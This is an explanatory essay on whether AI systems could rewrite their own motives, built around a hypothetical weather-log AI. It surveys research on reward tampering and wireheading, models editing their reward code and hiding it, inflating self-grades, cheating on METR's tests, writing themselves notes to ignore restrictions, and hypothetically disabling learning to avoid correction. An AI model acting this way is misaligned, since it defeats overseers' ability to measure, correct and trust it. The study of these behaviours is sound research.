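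An agent that navigates with the same camera its reward function uses has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent loses that reason. A more general remedy is Hibbard's proposal, which Everitt and colleagues develop, to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty.

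This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. Suppose one version of the agent records 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the numbers in the old order would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though neither the function nor the facts had changed.

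The weather-log AI has the same weakness if its new drive responds to anything that looks like a finished page. Its planner may aim to make real copies, but if a fake page can satisfy the drive, the drive would pull the AI towards making fakes.

### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek and presents it as an answer to Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The tweet dates from no later than April 2018, when Handelman (2018) reposted it on a security blog in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., 'The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence'*.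 The theorem is a joke and has no proof, though people often cite it as an argument.

The Kottke post also quotes an earlier version from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In a history book from the novel's future, simple machines do what they are told, while clever ones first work out whether doing the job or avoiding it would be easier. Some computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

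The argument from reward tampering is particularly strong against the perfectly motivated AI. Copying 200,000 logs at one a minute takes about 139 days of continuous work, but an AI that can edit its own motives could give itself the reward for a finished archive in a single step. Anyone who says the AI can remove its boredom has to explain why it wouldn't use the same ability to remove its interest in the job.

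Animals provide some evidence that direct reward can displace everything else. In experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats soon became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

Training could also leave an AI unsure what its reward depends on. Whenever the weather-log AI copies a log correctly in training, its reward counter goes up. Since the two always happen together, the AI can't tell from experience whether the copying or the counter matters. A capable agent could find out by changing the counter once and observing the result. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses a paper Cohen co-wrote about this ambiguity. The worry is that an advanced agent will take control of the immediate source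 of its reward and neglect the source its designers care about.

#### Replies to the theorem

The theorem assumes that the AI wants to avoid effort. But effort counts against an option only if the agent's own standard penalizes it. If that standard is the number of logs copied, finishing the archive scores 200,000 and editing the reward scores 0. The 139 days matter only if the AI has something better to do with them. Similarly, someone who wants to climb a mountain may not want a pill that produces the memory of having climbed it.

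In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues illustrate the same point with a human example. They imagine an implant that keeps its owner in ecstasy, stops working for long enough to let the owner meet their physical needs, and has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. Someone who simply added up future rewards would accept the implant, but someone who judged it by their present goals would refuse, because they would stop caring about those goals and never achieve them.

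Herd and colleagues doubt that judging by present goals is a complete defence. People have enjoyed new pleasures before, so the idea of a new and easy source of pleasure already appeals to them, and they might want the implant by their current standards. An AI that learned to value things by association could likewise come to value easy reward, and it would then tamper without abandoning its current standard. This is the best reply in defence of the theorem, but it applies only to agents that have learned to want reward itself.

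Even if the theorem were true, it would not make a superintelligent AI safe. Bach's joke suggests a harmless, idle AI, but one that has hacked its motives could become as hard to stop as the hedonistic agent. Herd and colleagues note that its only certain way to avoid human interference would be to eliminate humans.

### Reward as a training signal

The strong version of the theorem assumes that training an AI with reward makes it want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that the trained system need not be trying to get reward. His argument is about what reward does during training.

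The weather-log AI's attraction to novelty began as a reflex that led to reward when the AI sorted mixed bundles of papers. Training strengthened the reflex because it was active when the reward came, and the AI never needed any idea of reward. A piano student whose teacher nods at the good passages may likewise develop better fingering without coming to care about the nods.

If Turner is right, an AI that discovers its reward button may not want to press it. Suppose it wants to finish an archive and understands that pressing the button would train it to press the button again. It can foresee becoming a system that presses the button and no longer copies anything into the archive, which is a bad result by its current aims. People sometimes refuse an addictive drug for the same reason, even when they believe they would enjoy it.

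Turner's argument doesn't cover every design. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted in response to Turner, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some systems do target reward, because they plan by explicitly searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so a model may already be considering how to get a high score when it does something that earns one. Training could then strengthen that way of thinking along with the action. Turner's argument therefore shows that systems don't automatically come to want reward, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

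It also matters whether the system is still learning. *Two notions of a goal*, which discusses Turner's argument, points out that after training ends, an agent only acts on the goals it has, whereas people and other continual learners act and learn at the same time. Once learning has stopped, editing a reward function that the planner never uses has no effect on behaviour. The same is true of tampering, so the weather-log AI could set its reward to the maximum for everything and still have no incentive to stop work.

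A system that is still learning can train itself by editing its reward function. An AI that wants the archive could reward itself for each log it copies correctly, and gradually come to want to do the copying. A person does much the same by putting a coin in a jar after every run. If the AI rewarded itself for everything, it would reinforce whatever it happened to be doing.

### Desires that lag behind the reward function

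In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes a kind of AI in which reward and desire are separate parts. The agent learns to predict how the world works and how rewarding different outcomes will be, then plans with these predictions. It can't query the reward function about an imaginary outcome, so it learns what is rewarding only by experiencing outcomes and receiving rewards. Its desires are these learned estimates of reward, and they determine what it does.

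Byrnes pictures the learning process as a "little demon" that edits the agent's desires. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the outcome then brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world. It might, for example, adjust the desire for whatever the agent is thinking about when the reward arrives.

In this design, changing the reward function does not immediately change the AI's desires. If the weather-log AI has a desire of 2 for copying a log and changes the reward for copying to 10, its desire is still 2 at first. If each log it copies then closes a tenth of the gap between desire and reward, the desire rises to 2.8 after one log and to about 6.2 after seven. The new motivation grows with practice, whereas the inflated value of "a log on the desk" faded with practice because no reward supported it.

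An AI that wants to motivate itself this way may never copy enough logs for the new reward to take effect. If its desire to read about shipwrecks is 5, it may keep reading instead. It needs another way to get through the first few logs, such as blacking out the names of ships.

Tampering with the reward function would change the AI's desires just as slowly. If the function returned 10 for everything and the AI went on copying, its desire for copying would rise to about 6.2 after seven logs, exactly as before. An observer could not detect the tampering until the AI did something else, when an afternoon spent on shipwrecks would raise its desire for shipwrecks too.

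#### A dial that works at once

Byrnes also describes a design that allows faster changes. Here the demon trains separate assessments of each plan, and a simple formula combines them into a level of desire. He thinks human brains work roughly like this. For example, one assessment estimates whether a plan will lead to eating a lot of food, and the brain adds points to such plans when a person is hungry and subtracts points when they are overfull.

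For the weather-log AI, the formula might be

desire = 1 × progress + 3 × novelty

Suppose an AI's desire to do something equals its progress score plus three times its novelty score. Copying a log scores 1 for progress and 0.1 for novelty, so the desire to copy is 1.3. Reading about a shipwreck scores 0 and 1, so the desire to read is 3, and the AI reads. Lowering the weight on novelty from 3 to 0.3 changes the desires to 1.03 and 0.3, and the AI immediately returns to work. This weight is the closest match in the literature on reward to the single internal setting the AI adjusts in the original story. Byrnes wants human supervisors to have such a control, and compares it to a steering wheel that turns the car's wheels without delay. An AI with access to it could also tamper by replacing the whole formula with a large constant.

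#### Wanting reward among other things

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind. One reason is that learning stops when predictions are accurate. A child learns that sweets are rewarding and comes to desire them. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward. Her desire for sweets already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no error to correct and she doesn't come to desire the signals. An AI that already liked copying logs might similarly learn all about its reward counter without coming to want a higher count.

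This makes the Lebowski theorem less likely to hold for such agents. But an agent that understands the demon may try to stop it, since the demon can erase desires the agent cares about. Byrnes expects this by default. After making itself keen on rainfall, the weather-log AI could switch off its learning to stay that way, which would also prevent the institute from correcting it by further training.

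An AI might be able to bring its drives closer to its plan without editing them. Byrnes uses "desire" for everything that leads an agent to choose one available option over another. On his account, someone who exercises without wanting to has found a way of thinking about exercise that makes it attractive overall. Similarly, the weather-log AI might find copying dull when it thinks of the next page but attractive when it thinks of the finished record of past storms. Focusing on the record would bring its drives closer to its plan without access to its own code and with much less risk of tampering.

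### Drift and deliberate hacking

An edit that at first serves a goal may later change it. Herd and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent's effective goals can change.

- **Motivation drift** is an unplanned change in what the agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms.
- **Representation drift** is an unplanned change in how the agent understands the world, which changes what its goals apply to. Someone might decide that cows count as pets and start protecting them accordingly.
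- **Motivation hacking** is a deliberate edit to the agent's own motives.
- **Representation hacking** is a deliberate change to the agent's picture of the world, so that its goals seem to be fulfilled. An AI that values rabbits might simulate them to avoid the trouble of looking after real ones.

Motivation hacking roughly corresponds to tampering with the reward function, and representation hacking to tampering with its inputs. But Herd and colleagues define both by their purpose, which is to replace the agent's goals with ones that are "easier to attain". The weather-log AI makes its edit so that its existing goal is easier to work on, not to replace it with an easier one. The edit therefore isn't hacking in their sense, and it isn't drift either because it is deliberate, so the taxonomy doesn't cover the perfectly motivated AI.

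The AI's motivation may later change in two ways it didn't choose. Herd and colleagues observe that in people, things that predict reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people come to pursue money. After thousands of logs, the AI could likewise come to value copying apart from the archive. Its idea of what counts as a copied log might also shift, until a monthly total seemed as good as thirty daily figures.

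Preventing motivation drift can make a change in the AI's understanding of its goal more harmful. Designers could prevent drift by making a finished archive the AI's one fixed goal and never letting value spread to the means. But then everything the AI did would depend on what it understood by "archive", and if that understanding changed, it would have no other values to fall back on. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who, by contrast, loses his faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor, because he has come to value helping for its own sake.

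Predicting the results of every action and judging them by present goals helps to prevent hacking, but it takes far more computation than using quick learned estimates. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses quick estimates to direct its thinking and makes a full prediction before it acts, including before it edits its motives. The extra computation seems manageable for an AI that edits itself once and then copies logs for 139 days. Herd and colleagues still think preventing motivation hacking might be too difficult in practice.

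### The two acts side by side

The table compares reward tampering to the self-editing that the usual picture requires, in which the AI changes a drive but its planner keeps the same goal.

| | Rewriting a drive to fit the task | Tampering with reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent changes | A reflex, a learned desire or the rewards that train them | The reward function or the information it receives |
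| How the agent judges the change | By how much it helps the planner's present goal | By the reward it expects afterwards, or by its present reward function applied to false information |
| When the change takes effect | At once if it alters what guides action; otherwise through later learning | The signal rises at once; behaviour changes at once only if the agent plans for the signal |
| Whether the outside task still matters | Yes, because the planner still wants it done | Only as a way to keep the signal high |
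| What the agent then does | Works steadily until the task is finished | Stops, fakes the work or guards the signal |

The comparison holds in that both acts require the agent to alter part of its own evaluation, but the agents have different aims. The tamperer would be satisfied with a full score and an empty archive, while the perfectly motivated AI would regard that as failure. Only the tamperer would have a reason to press a button that produced the feeling of having finished.

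An edit made without the aim of tampering can still have the same outcome. An AI could make Edit B, a bonus for each copied log, sincerely intending to finish the archive, but mispredict the edit's effect and set the bonus so high that it never finished. Its reward would then be high and the task incomplete, just as if it had tampered.

An AI could also turn motivation itself into a signal, for example by measuring the conflict between its drives and its plans on a scale from 0 to 100 and trying to reduce the reading to 0. Adjusting each drive to support the right plan would be slow. Changing the plan to match the drives, as in Edit D, would be quicker, and making the gauge always show 0 would be quicker still. An AI that pursued perfect motivation for its own sake would therefore have the same incentive to tamper with the measure as one that pursued reward. The weather-log AI avoids this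 only as long as its reason for caring about inner conflict is that conflict delays the archive.

### Losing the means to notice a mistake

Self-editing, like tampering, can also remove the standard that would have revealed an error. Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that takes an agent's entire history into account and gives no reward to an agent that has cheated. This can deter an agent from falsifying its inputs, but it doesn't generally deter an agent from replacing the function, because the old function no longer determines the agent's reward after it is replaced.

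A drive can serve as a check in the same way. Suppose the institute accidentally sends the same 5,000 logs twice. An AI that found repetition unpleasant might notice the mistake, while one that had edited itself to enjoy every page might copy them all again. Its contentment after the edit would not be evidence that the work was worth doing.

The loss is usually smaller for the perfectly motivated AI. If it has edited only a reflex, its planner still aims to keep the archive accurate and can check for duplicates. A tamperer that plans for reward has replaced the standard its planner uses, so it would find nothing wrong even if it checked. This difference shrinks as the edit changes more of the planner's goals.

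One safeguard is to keep the final standard outside the agent. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that never treat a stored reward function as final. Such an agent tries to satisfy the reward function its user has in mind. It can't observe that function, so it uses what the user tells it as evidence. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the weather-log AI worked this way, it could make itself enjoy copying and still ask the institute whether it wanted the second batch.

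This approach has its own weaknesses. The agent might press people too forcefully for information about what they want. The approach also relies on assumptions about how people give corrections, and if those are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. For example, an AI that expected the institute to complain only about illegible copies could take "please stop" as a complaint about legibility, not a request to stop copying.

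## Whether today's systems can reach their own drives

To rewrite its drives, an AI needs access to whatever holds them and knowledge of what to change. A deployed large language model normally has neither. But researchers have built several set-ups in which a model can influence its own reward or training, and each provides part of what the weather-log AI would need.

### Where a language model meets reward

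Developers first train a language model, without any reward, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then train this base model further, partly by reinforcement learning. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the model favour the responses that scored higher. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), as in much of this work, the score applies to the complete response and not to each word.

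In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ + η r g

θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. g is the direction of change to the weights that would make the response more likely, r is the reward, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose the weather-log AI is a language model that is equally likely to copy the next log or to write a paragraph about a shipwreck. It copies the log and gets a reward of 1. If each option has a single adjustable score and the learning rate η is 0.2, the chance of copying rises from 50% to about 55%. The reward has no further effect after this update. The model doesn't store it and need not have received it as input. Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* is about this kind of training.

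After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed and nothing computes a reward. The model keeps the tendencies it learned from past rewards, but it has no ongoing reward to adjust.

### Reading and changing the weights

The pull towards shipwrecks would therefore be somewhere in the weights, which a model can't simply read. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls it infeasible to put a model's weights into its context, the text it can take in at one time. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models used in the paper, has about seven billion weights. Even at one token per weight, a context of a million tokens would hold about one in seven thousand of them.

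The weights also have no labels. Some methods try to locate the weights for a single fact, but a pull towards novelty would probably be harder to find because it affects the model's behavior across many subjects. A model that was allowed to overwrite its own weights and picked the new values by hand could easily ruin its ability to read old handwriting while staying just as interested in shipwrecks.

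Developers face much the same problem, even though they have full access to the weights. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of the nonprofit Palisade Research, as saying that developers have no way to go into a model and tell it "you need to actually care about what we care about". They change what models tend to do through training. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) reports on a technique that discourages models from cheating by changing how developers train them. A model that wanted different drives would probably have to get them through training too.

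### Notes that a model writes to itself

A model's behaviour also depends on the text it reads, and the model can add to that text. On long jobs, AI agents often write summaries of their progress and work from those later. The weather-log AI could add a line to its summary telling itself to ignore shipwrecks until it has finished the archive. It could do this without access to its weights, and delete the line afterwards. But the AI would still be drawn to shipwrecks, and the line would help only while the AI kept reading and following it.

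OpenAI found unrequested notes of this kind while training a research model. Astera's Russian-language report *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений* says OpenAI found 27 cases in which the model added unrelated instructions to its working summaries, some of them suggesting that it ignore its usual restrictions. In one case, the model wrote that it should not obey corporations or governments and could decide for itself when to refuse a user. It then continued the task without following that instruction, and OpenAI found no later change in behaviour connected with it.

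Such cases were rare and occurred in a separate training run whose results OpenAI did not use in the final model. OpenAI later fixed a technical fault in how the summaries were produced. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to make its motives fit a plan. Still, in that one case, writing down a new aim was not enough to make the model act on it.

### Editing reward code in an experiment

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of cheating would edit its own reward. The researchers trained the model in a series of environments that offered chances for increasingly serious cheating.

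1. In the earliest stage, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views.
2. In a later stage, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished.
3. At the end, it had access to a version of its own code and could edit that code to raise its reward.

The model never trained in the final environment, so anything it did there came from what it had learned earlier. It edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so the tampering seems to have resulted from the earlier training stages. Training the model not to flatter reduced the rate substantially but not to zero, and adding standard harmlessness training had no significant effect.

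The researchers made tampering more likely by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a hidden scratchpad for its plans. They made no claim about how often the models of the time would tamper in realistic conditions.

The edits also had no effect on the model itself. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) notes that the reward files models manipulated in 2024 research of this kind were not used in actual training. So the study shows that a model will occasionally alter the code that scores it if it can access that code. To gain a new drive this way, the model would also need many more rounds of training with the altered code, and the new rewards would have to favour the right actions. In Anthropic's illustrated example, the altered code always returns a perfect score of 100, which, like Edit C, would give the model no reason to prefer one action to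 another.

### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let models control a reward that did affect their training. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. They compared three conditions over 500 rounds of training.

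- In the first, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and the grade was its reward.
- In the second, the model graded itself, but its reward came from an outside check that ignored the grade.
- In the third, the model gave no grade, and its reward came from the outside check.

Africa and Ting prove that honest grading earns less in the first condition, for any discount factor, as long as honest grades average less than 1. This is because no plan can earn more than a perfect score at every step, which is also what tempts the hedonistic agent.

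The results fitted this prediction. When Llama's grades set its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. (The accuracy score comes from ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right.)

Separating grades from reward helped but didn't make all the grades accurate. On summaries, the average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 when grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining gap to overconfidence. On the other two tasks, where the right answer is clear, the separation eliminated the gap or made it slightly negative.

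They call the inflated grades wireheading, but the models needn't have planned it. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, the reward was high, and the update made high grades more likely. In this way, the models changed their own tendencies through what they wrote. The quality of the summary no longer affected the reward, so training didn't improve it.

A model can inflate its grades and still do the task. Mistral, for example, reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might either not inflate their grades or do so more subtly.

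A model can influence its training without grading itself. Developers often train a reward function on people's judgements of the model's responses, then update it with judgements of newer responses, so the model's present habits help determine what it will be rewarded for later. *Alignment Tampering* argues that this process can strengthen an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand, even if the model doesn't know it is in training. This influence changes the model's weights, but it is self-editing only if the model intends it.

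### Models that write their own training data

The method that Zweiger and colleagues developed, called SEAL, comes closer to deliberate self-editing. It has four steps.

1. The model reads some material, such as a passage of text.
2. It writes a "self-edit", which may be a list of facts that follow from the passage or a choice of training settings.
3. Ordinary training on the self-edit updates the model's weights.
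4. The updated model takes a test. If it does better than before, further training makes the model more likely to write self-edits of that kind.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about a passage it could no longer see. It got 32.7% right without training on the passage and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Also training on its own notes raised this to 39.7%. After it learned to write better notes, it got 47.0% right, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

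In another experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. On eight new puzzles, 20% of these self-edits led to a correct answer before the model had learned to choose well, and 72.5% did afterwards. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve when people chose the best settings.

The researchers also chose the objective. They supplied the passages, puzzles and tests, and they rewarded self-edits that improved the test results. The model chose only the self-edits, which it used to learn facts and solve puzzles, not to change its drives.

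The same method might change a drive, though. The weather-log AI could write thousands of examples in which a clerk passes over a shipwreck and copies the rainfall, then train on them. It wouldn't have to find the right weights, because training would adjust them. It would need permission to start a training run and a way to test whether the result was what it wanted.

The test matters because the model can't reliably predict what an edit will do. In the puzzle experiment, it produced 15 self-edits for each training puzzle, and only those that led to a correct answer earned a reward.

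Edits can also interfere with one another. When the researchers trained a model on one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. An AI that trained away its interest in shipwrecks might likewise become worse at reading faded ink, and it would notice only if it also tested that skill.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could eventually write its own test questions, and so learn from text that comes without them. The model would then choose part of the objective as well as how to pursue it. That could bring back the problem with self-grading, because the model might earn as much reward for easy questions as for useful ones.

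### Cheating on tests

More capable models already exploit flaws in their tests. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this measure as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed strategies. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

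The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, but it detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. NDTV reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all of them attempted to cheat.

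This is evidence of reward hacking, not self-editing, because the model exploited flaws in the tests while its weights stayed the same. The habit may well come from training, where cheating that gets past the grader earns reward and so becomes more likely. A weather-log AI with this habit might submit 200,000 invented pages without its drive to copy getting any stronger.

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places it below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But a model can do much of this research without doing all of it.

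### Working on a successor

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

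Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. These figures are self-reported, drawn from Anthropic's internal records such as Slack messages, and they don't separate work on a new model's motives from work on, say, its speed or programming ability.

A model that helps to train its successor doesn't change its own drives, although the full headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) calls the successor the next version "of itself". Suppose the weather-log AI helps to train a new model that has no interest in shipwrecks. The new model copies steadily, while the old one still stops whenever a ship goes down.

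This may not matter to the old AI if it cares only about the archive. A realistic agent would judge a successor as it judges an edit to itself, by how many logs end up copied, so it would have a reason to give the successor drives that suit the work. Training a successor also has an advantage over self-editing, because the old AI keeps its original standards and can use them to check the successor.

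The other difference is who makes the decision. Claude works on new models inside a company whose staff set the aims and supervise the work. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes research more efficient but people keep control of its direction. A model in this position might influence its successor's drives, but it couldn't choose them on its own.

A changed self can be hard to distinguish from a successor. Each set of 15 self-edits in the puzzle experiment produced 15 updated models, and the model that had written the edits still existed. Zweiger and colleagues also describe a version in which one model writes the edits and a separate model learns from them. If the institute retrained a copy of the weather-log AI on examples the AI had written, then deleted the original, the outcome would look much like self-editing, but the institute would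 have decided which of the two went on copying the logs.

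## Motives that change to fit past actions

An AI that can't edit its own drives might still come to want to do what it does, because motives can change to fit actions without anyone planning it. This happens to people. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that change to fit what a person can get. A clerk with no hope of other work, for example, might gradually come to like copying rainfall figures, without deciding to and perhaps without noticing the change.

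### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have studied a related effect, in which people come to prefer whatever they have chosen. In 1956, Jack Brehm introduced what is now called the free-choice experiment. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. For about fifty years, psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions are inconsistent. Someone who chose one poster over another but still sees the other's merits can reduce the discomfort by thinking less of it.

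Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, proved that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, as long as people's ratings are an imperfect guide to their preferences and their choices partly reflect them. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain why with an example like this one. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 out of 10 for poster A and 8 for poster B, but her ratings vary a little and she first gives both posters a 7. Asked to choose, she will probably take B because she likes it more. Her next ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 8. If they are 6 and 8, the gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 2, although she likes each poster as much as before.

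Chen and Risen looked for this false effect by having 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. All the students also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose after it, the prints they would later choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

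Later researchers found ways to remove the false effect. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings of letters, so their choices couldn't have reflected what they liked. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but their ratings didn't change when a computer chose for them.

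*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that controlled for the possibility that choices only reveal preferences people already had. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the analysis found no evidence that publication bias explained it. An earlier meta-analysis without this control had put the effect at 0.61. So choosing something does seem to make people like it more, though by less than the earlier estimate.

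A rating is only a report of what someone likes. But Izuma and Murayama also cite a properly controlled brain-imaging study in which activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, followed the same pattern as the ratings. This suggests that people's wants had changed as well as their answers, although the effect on ratings in that study was statistically weak.

### GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin

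Another common test of cognitive dissonance asks people to write an essay against their own view, then measures whether their view has shifted. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a version of it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each of 150 trials, the model wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. It then answered four questions about Putin's record on a seven-point scale. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, but its answers still shifted strongly toward the essay's view of him.

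This might happen only because the essay was still in the model's context, where favourable text tends to produce more favourable text. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that the essay would have this effect whether or not the model had a choice about what to write. In half of the 900 trials in a second study, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows the model's average opinion of Putin afterwards, in standard deviations from the overall average.

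| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when the model was following orders and 2.32 when it had a nominal choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another language model, didn't account for this. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o behaves in some ways as though it had a self whose free choices affect its later attitudes.

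In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study but varied who wrote the essay. The model's ratings shifted to match the essay even when the user supplied it, so the shift did not require the model to act against its own view. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between ordering the model to write an essay and offering it a choice, which is the stronger evidence for dissonance. They argue that the difference needs no special explanation, because offering a choice changes the prompt, and small changes to a prompt often have large effects on a model's answers. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they offer new data against the critique.

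It is also doubtful that people behave this way. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a classic 1983 essay experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The original had ten people in each group. In the replication, writing against their own view shifted people's attitudes more than writing a neutral essay did, but stressing that they were free to refuse made no significant difference. GPT-4o was therefore more sensitive to the offer of a choice than the people in the replication were. The model may have learned the textbook account of dissonance from its training text and reproduced it.

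The GPT-4o experiments show a change in behaviour but give little reason to think that any motive changed. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the shift depended on the text in its context, and a new conversation would begin without the essay. An agent on a long job, however, keeps much of its past work in its context. If the weather-log AI's notes contained many remarks on the rainfall record's value, it might rate copying more highly as it went on. If it had spent the morning on shipwrecks, its notes might lead it to rate shipwrecks more highly instead. Like Edit D, which rewards whatever the agent already does, this effect would support bad habits as readily as good ones.

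### One act, several possible motives

Training changes the weights, so its effects can last. Reward strengthens whatever tendencies produced a response, and different tendencies can produce the same response. So two models could do the same thing, receive the same reward and end up with different motives.

Suppose the weather-log AI is still in training and comes to a page it can't read. It makes up plausible figures, and the grading program accepts them. It may have guessed because its instructions said that guesses were acceptable in practice runs, because it wanted a high score, or because it had no objection to deceiving the institute. The reward strengthens whichever of these reasons led to the guess.

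These possibilities would lead to different behavior after training ends. An AI that had only been following instructions would copy honestly once the instructions required it. An AI that wanted a high score would guess whenever it expected a grader to accept the result. An AI that had become more willing to deceive the institute might also lie about how many logs it had finished, or about something unrelated to the archive.

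Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in other ways too, an effect they call emergent misalignment. If this spread depends on what the behaviour expresses as well as on the behaviour itself, developers might reduce it by giving the model a more innocent reason for the same act.

### Permitting the bad behaviour during training

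Inoculation prompting is an attempt to do this. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then remove it afterwards. They hope the model will learn to misbehave only when told to, much as an actor can play a thief without becoming one.

In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (October 2025), researchers trained models on insecure code with an added instruction describing the model as "a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested the models without that instruction, the models very rarely showed the broader misbehaviour.

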